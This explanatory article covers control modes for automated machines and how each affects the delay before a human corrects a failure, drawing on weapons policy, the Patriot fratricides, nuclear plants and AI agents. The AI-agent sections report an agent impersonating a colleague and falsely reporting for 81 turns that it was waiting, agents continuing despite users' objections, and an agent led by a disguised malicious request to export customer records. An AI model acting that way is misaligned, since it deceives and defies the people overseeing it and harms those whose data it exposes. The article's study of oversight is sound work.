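# Semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous operation: how the control mode affects the time it takes to correct a failure

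## What are the three control modes?

The control mode of an automated machine determines what a human can do about its behaviour during a task. Writers on automation usually distinguish three modes. In semi-autonomous operation, which many of them call "human in the loop", the machine does a task, then waits for a human's approval before it continues. In supervised operation ("human on the loop"), the machine continues by default while a human watches and can stop or redirect it. In fully autonomous operation ("human out of the loop"), no human can observe the machine and intervene during the task. All three occur in weapons, cars, industrial plants, financial markets and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf.

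The differences between the modes matter most when something goes wrong. A failure is any behaviour that the machine's operator did not intend. It can be caused by a broken part, a software bug, a hacker, an unfamiliar environment or the operator's own mistake. Corrective action is the human step that stops the machine or returns it to what the operator wanted. The time to corrective action runs from the start of the failure until that step takes effect, and the machine can keep doing harm during that time.

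Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, linked the time it takes to correct a failure to the control mode. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) used the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing machine could do before a human corrects it, and said it depends mainly on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. He was writing about weapons, but his first examples came from the home and the road, and his definitions of the three modes are not specific to the military.

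### The thermostat

One of those examples is a household thermostat. When its owner goes out, the thermostat keeps sensing the temperature and switching the heating on and off, and she learns how it performed only when she comes home. Scharre counts it as fully autonomous while she is away.

The same thermostat can become supervised if it is connected to the owner's phone. Scharre specifies in a footnote that she must be observing it at the time and be able to change it remotely. An app that only shows the temperature fails the second condition, and an app she never opens fails the first. A thermostat can therefore switch between supervised and fully autonomous operation several times a day as she opens and closes the app, even if nobody touches its settings. Scharre gives no example of a semi-autonomous thermostat, but one would message the owner before each change and wait for her reply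 before adjusting the boiler.

Suppose the temperature sensor sticks at a low reading, so the thermostat keeps calling for heat in a house that is already hot. If the owner is out and the thermostat has no phone link, the heating runs until she gets home. With the link, it runs until she opens the app, realises that the house cannot still be cold after five hours of heating, and turns the boiler off. The semi-autonomous model needs her approval before it turns the boiler on, so the boiler stays off if she refuses. The same fault does different amounts of damage because the time to corrective action differs.

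But an owner at the office sees only the false reading, so she would probably say yes. Scharre attaches a similar caveat to semi-autonomous systems in general. He assumes an operator who has enough information to make an informed decision, not one who approves as a formality.

### One machine, several modes

In that example, the thermostat stayed the same and only the owner's position changed. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the relationship between the human and the machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of task it performs. A system can change in any of these respects without changing in the others.

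People most often confuse the control mode with the system's complexity. An old mechanical thermostat reacts to a threshold, while a modern "learning" thermostat adapts to the household, yet both run fully autonomously in an empty house with no phone link. In a statement to a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, which CNAS (2015) published, Scharre pointed out that a very intelligent system can still have a human in or on the loop, and that an autonomous weapon need not be very intelligent.

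Complexity also affects risk, but in a different way from the control mode. Scharre's 2016 report divides effective control into two abilities. The operator must be able to predict how the machine will behave, so that it is used only where it works, and must be able to correct it when it still misbehaves. Complexity makes prediction harder, because even trained operators and designers lose track of the conditions under which the machine will fail. The control mode determines the operator's ability to correct it.

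The type of task determines the inherent hazard, meaning how much harm the task can do in its setting if the machine does it wrongly. Scharre and Horowitz compare a toaster with a landmine. Both use very simple mechanical switches and run with the human out of the loop once someone activates them. A long delay in correcting a failure ruins a slice of bread in the first case and could kill someone in the second. They conclude that it is meaningless to call a machine "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous" without naming the task.

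*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), by Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute, describes a car that mixes the three modes. The car needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, so lane changes are semi-autonomous. It chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so routing is supervised. Its emergency braking is fully autonomous and happens too fast for any human to correct in the moment. The driver may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, but that can't correct a stop already under way.

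Emergency braking counts as fully autonomous if, as Scharre says, fully autonomous operation means in practice that the operator cannot observe the system and correct it "in sufficient time". This holds even though the driver sits in the car, sees the road and has pedals, and so appears to be supervising. The border between supervised and fully autonomous operation therefore depends on how fast the human can act compared with the machine, and a stop button alone does not make a task supervised.

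A weapon's control mode can also differ from task to task. Militaries have used "fire and forget" missiles and torpedoes for more than seventy years, as Scharre told the UN delegates, and once a crew releases one, nobody can control it. Such a weapon is fully autonomous in steering towards its target but not in choosing it, because a human launched it at a specific target. Scharre reserved the term "autonomous weapon" for a system that chooses its own targets, and urged delegates to ask about the control mode for each task separately.

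### From supervisory control to Directive 3000.09

Scharre drew on an older vocabulary from the engineering of remote-controlled machines. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the picture of the loop to work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors, who distinguished direct teleoperation from supervisory control. In teleoperation, a human drives the distant machine. In supervisory control, the machine does its own "decision making and control", and the human monitors it, operates it at times and reprograms it. Sheridan's diagram shows a circuit in which sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to actuators (motors, valves and the like). An extension of the circuit runs through a human, who is then literally in a loop. Much of this human's work is watching and occasionally intervening, which later writers would describe as being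 *on* the loop.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a ten-level scale of automation that became the standard reference. The scale ranks systems by how much authority the machine has, and they applied it separately to each stage of a task, from gathering information to carrying out an action. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it carries out the suggestion automatically unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

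Other writers produced their own scales, and the levels rarely matched. Scharre and Horowitz report that by 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, had rejected the idea of levels. Their three modes are much coarser than ten levels, but they keep the information that matters for correcting a failure: whether the machine waits for a human, whether a human can stop it, or neither.

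The US Department of Defense wrote similar categories into policy in Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in November 2012. Scharre also led the working group that drafted the directive, according to the note that introduces Scharre (2023), a commentary on the revised version. The 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the January 2023 revision kept this definition but removed the word "human". The 2023 definition also explicitly includes "operator-supervised" systems, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2023).

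The directive has the same three kinds of operation as Scharre's report, but it treats supervised weapons as a special case of autonomous weapons and puts semi-autonomous weapons in a separate category. This grouping affects which weapons need senior approval. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Supervised weapons are exempt only for certain defensive tasks against objects, such as intercepting a sudden or massed attack on a base or a crewed vehicle. The Department of Defense allowed much the same in 2012, but only to defend crewed sites and platforms, and never with humans as the targets. The 2023 text added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

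Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended must either end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. If it obtains that input and continues, it has moved from autonomous to semi-autonomous operation while in use.

The directive is due for another revision. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and called for a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have been made public, so the 2023 version is still the one to use. The memorandum contains little about control modes, but it requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the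 ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". These are roughly the two conditions for supervising any automatic system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the existing definitions need only an update, although the article begins with the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

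### The objection to loops

Wilson and colleagues think the problem is the loop metaphor. In Sheridan's sense, a control loop is a path that returns to its start. Sensors take measurements, a controller selects an action, actuators carry it out, and the sensors measure again. Most AI systems now labelled "human in the loop" are instead decision systems, which sort patients or score applicants. They take in information from many sources but do not routinely send the decision back to each one, so there is no loop for the human to be in. Wilson and colleagues allow one exception, interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback continues to train the model, but they note that nobody designed these learning loops to provide oversight.

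The second complaint is broader. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to act. In engineering, a controller in the loop changes what the machine does. A company can therefore say it has a human in the loop when that person is only kept informed, and let customers believe that the person has control. The paper calls this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and points to a legal incentive for it. Some rights under the European Union's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company can avoid them by giving a human a nominal role.

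A recent case suggests that the worry is fair. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document for a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems "in which a human initiates actions", and looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates the actions and humans monitor. In Scharre's scheme, "human in the loop" means that the machine stops and waits for approval, whereas a person who initiates an action may have no further say in it, as with a homing missile. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but that statement doesn't specify what the human can see or how late they can still say no.

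Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, mostly in decision tasks. The review is good evidence against assuming that adding a human improves decisions, but weaker evidence about failures, because a person who slightly worsens the average decision could still stop a disaster.

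The literal point about loops barely weakens Scharre's scheme, because weapons, cars and thermostats have sensors and actuators and are control systems in the full sense. Confusing informing with controlling is more serious, but Scharre's definitions, unlike their nicknames, already avoid this. Under them, an owner who can read her thermostat but cannot change it is not supervising it.

### Gates and switches

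Baum and Laux also distrust the loop metaphor, and define its terms by the human's causal role. A human is "in the loop" of a decision process if the process can never produce an effective output without her contribution. She is "on the loop" if the process produces an output in every default run, meaning every run in which nobody outside it steps in, and there is some possible run in which she intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that output, or changes the process itself. They compare the human in the loop to a gate, and the human on the loop to a switch on a process that runs anyway.

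It is easy to turn this into a test: imagine that the human has fallen asleep. If everything stops at the point where her answer is due, she was a gate and the operation is semi-autonomous. If the process carries on, but she could have changed the result had she been awake, she was a switch and the operation is supervised. And if it carries on and even an alert human could not have changed the result in time, the operation is fully autonomous for that task. (Baum and Laux use "on the loop" more broadly than Scharre does. They extend it to people who review the results later or set limits beforehand, neither of whom can stop the task in hand.)

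The test is useful for classifying a veto window, a limited time in which a human may say no before the machine acts anyway. Levels 5 and 6 of the old scale can look almost identical on a screen, because in both the computer displays a proposed action and waits while a human reads it. If the operator falls asleep, a level 5 machine keeps waiting, but a level 6 machine acts when the timer runs out. The level 6 machine never needed her contribution in order to act, so a veto window is a form of supervision, not approval. The scale treats the step from 5 to 6 as one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind there.

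The mode depends on what the machine does when nobody responds, not on how long it waits. A machine that waits a full day for objections and then goes ahead is still supervised, while one that waits ten seconds and cancels the action if nobody answers has an approval gate. The difference matters a lot for correcting failures, because an inattentive human at a gate delays the work, while an inattentive human with a veto lets the failure through.

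Directive 3000.09 makes its main distinction in roughly the same place. It defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets "without further intervention", that is, if it will engage when the operator does nothing. Supervised weapons therefore count as autonomous under the directive, even though their operators can stop them.

This addresses the vagueness in the objection, because an engineer or a regulator can check a system's design to see what happens when the human does nothing. Saying that "a human is in the loop" doesn't answer that question. Under this test, the human who initiates an action in the Pentagon's doctrine is a gate at its start, but the doctrine's phrase doesn't specify whether she has a switch afterwards. The answer depends on where one takes the process to begin and end, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, so anyone who applies the test has to name the task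 first.

To establish the human's actual powers, Wilson and colleagues ask who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any meaningful effect. The distinction between gate and switch settles only the position and some of the timing. Baum and Laux acknowledge that it does not cover what the person sees or whether she uses her position well. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without reading still meets their definition of a gate. They would not call her an overseer, a term they reserve for people whom an organisation has systematically prepared to monitor a system and who are in a position to intervene and substantially reduce its risks. They also claim that a well-run switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. That may well be right, but no definition can show it, because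 it depends on how often people at a gate examine what they approve and how quickly people with a switch notice that they need it.

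## What makes up the delay between a failure and its correction?

The time to corrective action is the sum of several shorter delays. The failure first has to become visible, and then someone has to notice it, understand what is going wrong and decide what to do. The command then has to reach the machine, and the machine has to carry it out. In the case of the stuck thermostat, the fault stays invisible for the first hour or so because a low reading and a running boiler look normal on the owner's phone. Her command to switch the boiler off takes a second or two to arrive, so almost all of the delay comes before she sends it.

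Scharre attributes the delay in supervised operation to slow communications and to the time a person needs to understand the problem and choose a correction. Engineers who study plant operators divide the human part into more steps. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) divides the response to an alarm in a chemical plant into "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act". The *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a 2022 method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for estimating how often reactor operators will fail at a task, has nearly the same four steps and adds coordination between teams.

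### Where the time goes

A failure can run for a long time before it produces an obvious symptom. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of AI agents built on large language models. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between error and symptom was 67% of the run. But they defined the symptom as the wrong final answer or the end of the run, so the gap overstates how long it took for evidence of the error to appear. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the symptom, and in 32 of these the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on it in only seven. A language model annotated the runs and no human checked the annotations, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that much of the delay came after the evidence had appeared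 and gone unused.

Finding the cause of a failure can take far longer than noticing the failure. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre describes based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's account, the automatic safety systems and the operators both responded within 13 seconds. But a valve in the emergency cooling system was wrongly shut, and a pressure-release valve had stuck open. A repair tag hid the first valve's indicator light, and the second valve's light had failed. In a control room with some 2,000 alarms, the operators took eight minutes to find the shut valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, and some of their actions in the meantime were wrong. On Apollo 13, the crew heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded, but they and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the cause. In both cases, everyone already knew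 that something was wrong, so a louder alarm would hardly have helped.

Deciding and acting can also involve more than one person. The NRC staff tell analysts to allow for the time teams spend reaching agreement, getting authorisation, travelling to the equipment and waiting for the system to respond. In their example, a crew takes about 30 minutes to recognise that it should use a portable generator and to get the generator working, though this might range from 25 minutes for highly experienced staff to 40 for less experienced staff.

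A supervisor can complete all of these steps and still have no effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, sorts 695 cases by what went wrong. In 152, the failure went undetected. In 60, people could see it but had no real chance to stop it, and in 42, someone tried and failed to stop the agent or take over. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on or escalated despite the user's objections. These counts come from a collection of incidents and don't give the odds for a typical agent, but they include a step that Scharre's account leaves out, in which the machine receives the command and doesn't obey it.

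The control mode determines which of these steps take place while the machine is still acting.

| Step | Semi-autonomous | Supervised | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure becomes visible | At the next approval gate, if the proposed action reveals it | When the display reveals it | Usually after the task |
| Someone notices | The machine asks for an answer, so nobody has to keep watch | Depends on the supervisor's attention | Usually after the task |
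| Someone understands and decides | The machine waits | The machine keeps acting | Too late for this task |
| The command arrives | No stop command needed | Takes as long as the communication link takes | No command can arrive in time |
| The machine obeys | It has already stopped | Takes as long as the machine needs to halt | It stops when the task, fuel or ammunition runs out |

A gate halts the machine before anyone knows whether something is wrong. People still take just as long to think, but the delay only holds up the work and does no damage. If the communication link breaks or the operator falls asleep, a machine at a gate waits, while a supervised one keeps going and is in effect fully autonomous. A veto window falls in between, because the supervisor can think before the machine acts, but only until the timer runs out.

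A gate covers only the actions that the machine proposes. Suppose the owner of the semi-autonomous thermostat approves the heating in the morning and the sensor sticks an hour later. The thermostat never proposes to switch the boiler off, so she gets no approval request, and the boiler runs until she notices the heat. More generally, a failure that begins just after an approval can continue until the next gate, and the designer decides when that gate occurs.

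### The time available

A correction has to arrive while people can still prevent or undo the harm. Chemical engineers call a version of this limit the process safety time. The safety standard that Akintoye and Harrow quote defines it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing. They estimate it by subtracting the value at which an alarm sounds from the equipment's design limit, then dividing by the rate of change. If a compressor's alarm sounds at 80°C, its limit is 120°C and the temperature rises by 2°C a minute, its operators have 20 minutes.

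The alarm and the limit in that example come from a real design for a para-xylene plant, but the rate does not. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three emergencies in that plant: an overheating compressor, an overpressured column and a column whose liquid was draining away. An industry guideline recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three emergencies left much less time, so the engineers concluded that an alarm with a human response would not be an effective layer of protection. Some machines are too fast for a supervisor to correct even when each of their actions takes minutes.

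Engineers often measure the delay from the alarm, which leaves out the first part of it. *Operator Response Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, the association behind the guideline, defines response time as the time from the alarm to the moment when action is required. Akintoye and Harrow's calculation also starts at the alarm, even though the standard starts at the failure. In their compressor scenario, the temperature is 62°C when the failure occurs. If it rose at a constant rate, 31% of the time between the failure and the limit would pass before the alarm at 80°C. In the draining column, the share would be 46%. The time to corrective action and the time available must both be measured from the failure, or the comparison will make one of them look better than it is.

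Averages can be misleading here too. The NRC staff treat the time required and the time available as uncertain, and calculate the probability that the first exceeds the second. They note that most crews finish close to the typical time but a few take much longer. Suppose half of the crews in the generator example finish within 30 minutes and 95% within 40. If the plant can last exactly 40 minutes, the typical crew has ten minutes to spare, but one crew in 20 finishes too late.

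Sometimes there is almost no time to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a financial firm whose AI agent received a malicious request that looked like routine administration and exported 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the log recorded it only after the data had left, so even an alert supervisor with an excellent stop button would have been too late to prevent it.

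In other tasks, the chance to repair the harm fades gradually. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where human staff took over customer-service conversations from an AI. Their help was substantially less effective when an algorithm called them in because of the customer's emotions than when it detected a technical problem or a human started the handover. By the time the algorithm responded to the customer's emotions, their mood had already deteriorated. Late timing may not explain the whole difference, since angry customers may be harder to satisfy for other reasons.

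### Stopping a machine and undoing its effects

At Three Mile Island, automatic control rods stopped the nuclear chain reaction soon after the accident began. But the core still produced heat, and the damage continued because the core was not getting the cooling water it needed.

Corrective action ends the failure, but repairing what the machine has already done can take much longer. For this reason, the NRC's estimate of the time required runs until the plant reaches the required temperature and pressure, not just until an operator opens a valve or starts a pump. Reaching those conditions typically takes much longer than starting the cooldown. It makes sense to count the time the same way for any machine whose effects keep growing after it stops.

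An engineer can restore an AI agent to an earlier saved state, which is not possible with a reactor, but this does not undo what the agent changed elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not change the account name back.

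Restoring a machine can also bring the original fault back. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the runs, but no response fully removed the error, and a typical response changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief. These results suggest that halting a machine and immediately restarting it may correct very little. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

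### Damage potential and risk

Scharre uses a self-driving car to show how the two parts of damage potential, the inherent hazard and the time to corrective action, can each vary. The car is less hazardous on a closed track than on a crowded street. A steering wheel and a brake shorten the time to corrective action if the person inside can use them soon enough. Scharre calls these controls "merely the illusion of control" when the person is inattentive and the car is in dense traffic at highway speed. An attentive person in a slow car may not be able to prevent the first collision, but can use the controls to keep the car from running down one pedestrian after another.

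For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the area that the weapon can reach. He compares two existing weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a human has chosen, while the Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to find a wrong target, but it could hit only one because it destroys itself in the attack. A fully autonomous drone with the same fault and several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all. A human who had to approve each of the drone's targets could halt the attacks after the first mistake.

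Scharre uses "risk" to mean both a machine's damage potential and its probability of failing. A machine that could do enormous damage may therefore be a smaller risk than a mildly dangerous one if it fails rarely enough. Damage potential can rise while the probability of failure falls, and Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. He still worries about autonomous weapons, partly because many identical ones could fail at once (discussed in a later section).

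### A worked example

Scharre gives no equation. The following formula is only an illustration of his account, for machines that do harm through a series of separate actions:

$$D = k \times \min(rT,\; M)$$

Here $D$ is the damage, $k$ is the damage from one wrong action, $r$ is the number of wrong actions per second, $T$ is the time to corrective action in seconds, and $M$ is the number of actions the machine has left. A greater inherent hazard means a larger $k$. The cap $M$ is set by ammunition, fuel or the end of the shift.

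A machine that acts every 10 seconds completes 2,880 actions in an eight-hour shift. Once it fails, every action is wrong until someone corrects it. If a supervisor does so after two minutes, it completes 12 wrong actions. If nobody is watching and it fails halfway through the shift, it completes 1,440, which is also roughly the average if the failure is equally likely to begin at any point. The unwatched machine therefore completes 120 times as many wrong actions per failure, and would have to fail 120 times less often to complete the same number on average. The supervisor makes no difference if the failure begins in the last two minutes, because the shift ends before she reacts.

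The figure of 12 wrong actions holds only if she always reacts in two minutes. If two minutes is just her typical time, and her times vary as much as the NRC staff assume for reactor control rooms, one response in 20 will take longer than about 3.2 minutes and allow at least 19 wrong actions. Missing a failure altogether is much worse. If she misses one in a hundred and the machine then runs to the end of its shift, the average rises from 12 wrong actions to about 26.

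The formula also assumes that every wrong action does the same amount of harm. That is reasonable for a machine that sends faulty invoices, but not for the chemical plant, where rising pressure may do no harm for several minutes and then burst a vessel. For harm of that kind, it is more useful to compare the delay with the time available, because a correction that comes slightly too late may prevent almost none of the damage.

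### What a gate lets through

Now put an approval gate in front of every action. Suppose the reviewer catches each wrong action with probability $c$, and shuts the machine down for repair as soon as she catches one. The chance that exactly $n$ wrong actions get through first is $(1-c)^n c$, and the average number is

$$\frac{1-c}{c}$$

A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong actions lets through an average of 0.11 before catching one, and a reviewer who catches 10% lets through nine. Even the second reviewer does slightly better than the supervisor with a two-minute delay, because the reviewer gets another chance to catch the failure with every action. On average, the reviewer does worse than this supervisor only if $c$ is below 1/13, or about 8%. But at $c = 0.1$, the reviewer still lets through more than the supervisor's 12 wrong actions about a quarter of the time.

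Whether the reviewer's first catch ends the failure makes a large difference. If she only rejects the action in front of her and lets the machine continue, she also has to catch every later error. The agents in Wang's sample made a similarly limited correction when they changed the next step but kept the false belief. With 1,440 wrong actions still to come, a reviewer who catches 90% of them lets 144 through. To match the supervisor's 12, she would have to catch more than 99%.

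The comparison favours the gate more when the machine is faster. If the machine runs 100 times faster, it acts ten times a second, and the same two-minute delay allows 1,200 wrong actions. The supervisor would have to correct it within 1.2 seconds to keep the number at 12. The gate still lets through only 0.11 or nine wrong actions on average, because the machine can't act again until the reviewer answers. But the machine also can't act faster than she reads, so it loses most of its added speed. One compromise is to let each approval cover 100 actions. If she still catches 90% of the wrong batches, about 11 wrong actions get through on average, because each batch she misses contains a hundred.

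These estimates for the gate assume that each review is an independent chance to catch the error, which is often untrue. Many of the reasons people miss errors, which the next section examines, don't change from one action to the next. A reviewer who believes the thermostat's false reading at ten o'clock will probably believe it at eleven. In the extreme case, a reviewer who misses the first wrong action misses all the others. With $c = 0.9$, she then stops the failure at once nine times in ten and lets all 1,440 wrong actions through one time in ten. The average is 144 wrong actions, compared with 0.11 from the formula.

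A milder dependence also does harm. Suppose the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching the first wrong action but, after accepting one, has a 10% chance of catching each later one. She then accepts an average of one wrong action, nine times the formula's figure. A test of how often reviewers catch isolated errors would give 90% in all of these cases, so it doesn't show how well a gate will stop a failure that repeats.

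The NRC staff similarly warn that, after a mistake, operators have "no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors", and that a second chance is worth less if it relies on the same context as the first. This also limits the benefit of a second reviewer. Two people who each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent. But if both read the same misleading screen, they may miss mostly the same errors, so their combined miss rate stays near 10%.

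## Does waiting for human approval stop failures in time?

An approval gate can't be too late to stop the action it guards, because the machine does nothing until someone answers. However, the person answering may not recognise a bad action.

According to Scharre, requiring human approval lets the reviewer refuse a wrong action before it does any harm, and the pause between actions keeps one error from leading to the next. He compares the human to the circuit breakers in financial markets, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. In what accident researchers call a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off another before anyone can react. Requiring approval loosens the coupling, but only if the reviewer learns of one error before approving the next action.

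Approval gates fail for several reasons. The reviewer may lack the information that would reveal the error, or the error may show only after the action. Each step may also look harmless even though the combined result is wrong. For example, if a thermostat needs approval for each half-degree increase, a reviewer could reasonably approve ten increases in an afternoon and leave the house five degrees too hot. Reviewers may also start approving out of habit. The US Army's Patriot batteries had all of these problems within about ten days in 2003 and shot down two friendly aircraft.

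### The Patriot's two modes

The Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises it, so this mode has an approval gate. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, which is supervised operation. In either mode, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

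Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where the computer is much more likely to misidentify an object. The Army therefore instructed the first crews, in 1984, not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to take part in every step of the interception. Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the result. He warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper but did not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

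### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. (Scharre gives the date as 24 March.) The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried it with their identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

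Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and not just the threat from Iraq, so they were loose enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and its crew didn't know. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead IFF. (The board also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but by this it means working without a direct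 link to headquarters, not firing without approval.)

Scharre counts the computer's identification, the IFF and the human as three independent safeguards that failed together, but the British findings suggest that they were not independent. The computer used a missing IFF reply as one of the criteria for identifying a hostile missile. A crew member who saw the missile symbol and then noticed the missing reply might feel that she had two reasons to fire, even though the missing reply had already helped to produce the symbol. In that case, the human check added little because it relied on the same missing reply.

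Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the air defence crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the aircraft had really been a missile, waiting could have killed them. Waiting for human approval is usually harmless, but in air defence the danger comes from outside the machine, so a slow review also carries risk.

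Accounts differ on how much human approval the battery needed before firing. Scharre writes that it was in a semi-autonomous mode and that the operator authorised the launch. The British board's description of a crew deciding whether to engage supports this. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which investigated Patriot's performance in the war, called the operating protocol "largely automatic", and Hawley implies that batteries were already using the automatic mode before the Tornado was lost. Both versions could be true. Hawley mentions an automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, so the battery may have been set to fire at those by itself and to wait for approval against everything else.

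### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which in effect added an approval step to a supervised system.

On 2 April, Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile based on a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

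Hawley thinks the missile's own seeker then searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Scharre considers this possible but unproven. The Register (2004) named the pilot, who died instantly, as Lieutenant Nathan White, and reported that two Patriots shot him down as he was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*.

The new gate made the machine wait for a human order. It failed because the director misunderstood what the order would do. The director meant to approve only a preparation, but with the batteries' settings, the order also approved a launch. This was a version of the harmless-looking step, since the order seemed sensible to someone who didn't know what would come next. AI agents that ask for permission one command at a time have a similar weakness, which a later section covers. More time to consider the order would have helped only if the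 director had used it to check the mode.

Once the launchers were ready, the humans could only veto the engagement. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, because it believed there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because both crews did what they had been trained to do.

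Scharre writes that humans "were in the loop for both engagements", but by his own account the second battery, which fired on the F/A-18, was in an "auto-fire" mode. It needed a human order before it could fire, but once the order was given it would have fired even if everyone had fallen asleep. So the operation was semi-autonomous until the order and supervised from then on. The F/A-18 is therefore a poor example of a human reviewing a specific target and making the wrong decision, and the Tornado is a much better one.

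### Did human control keep two errors from becoming many?

Scharre argues that the people overseeing Patriot didn't prevent the accidents but did limit the damage. They regained control quickly once they saw the problem, so individual accidents did not become "mass fratricide". He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

He bases this on the Tornado, whose loss had more ordinary causes than the F/A-18's, which were so unusual that they probably wouldn't have recurred. A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy battery and destroyed the radar, but nobody died. Patriot batteries had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. It's reasonable to infer from these incidents that the same mistake was likely to happen again.

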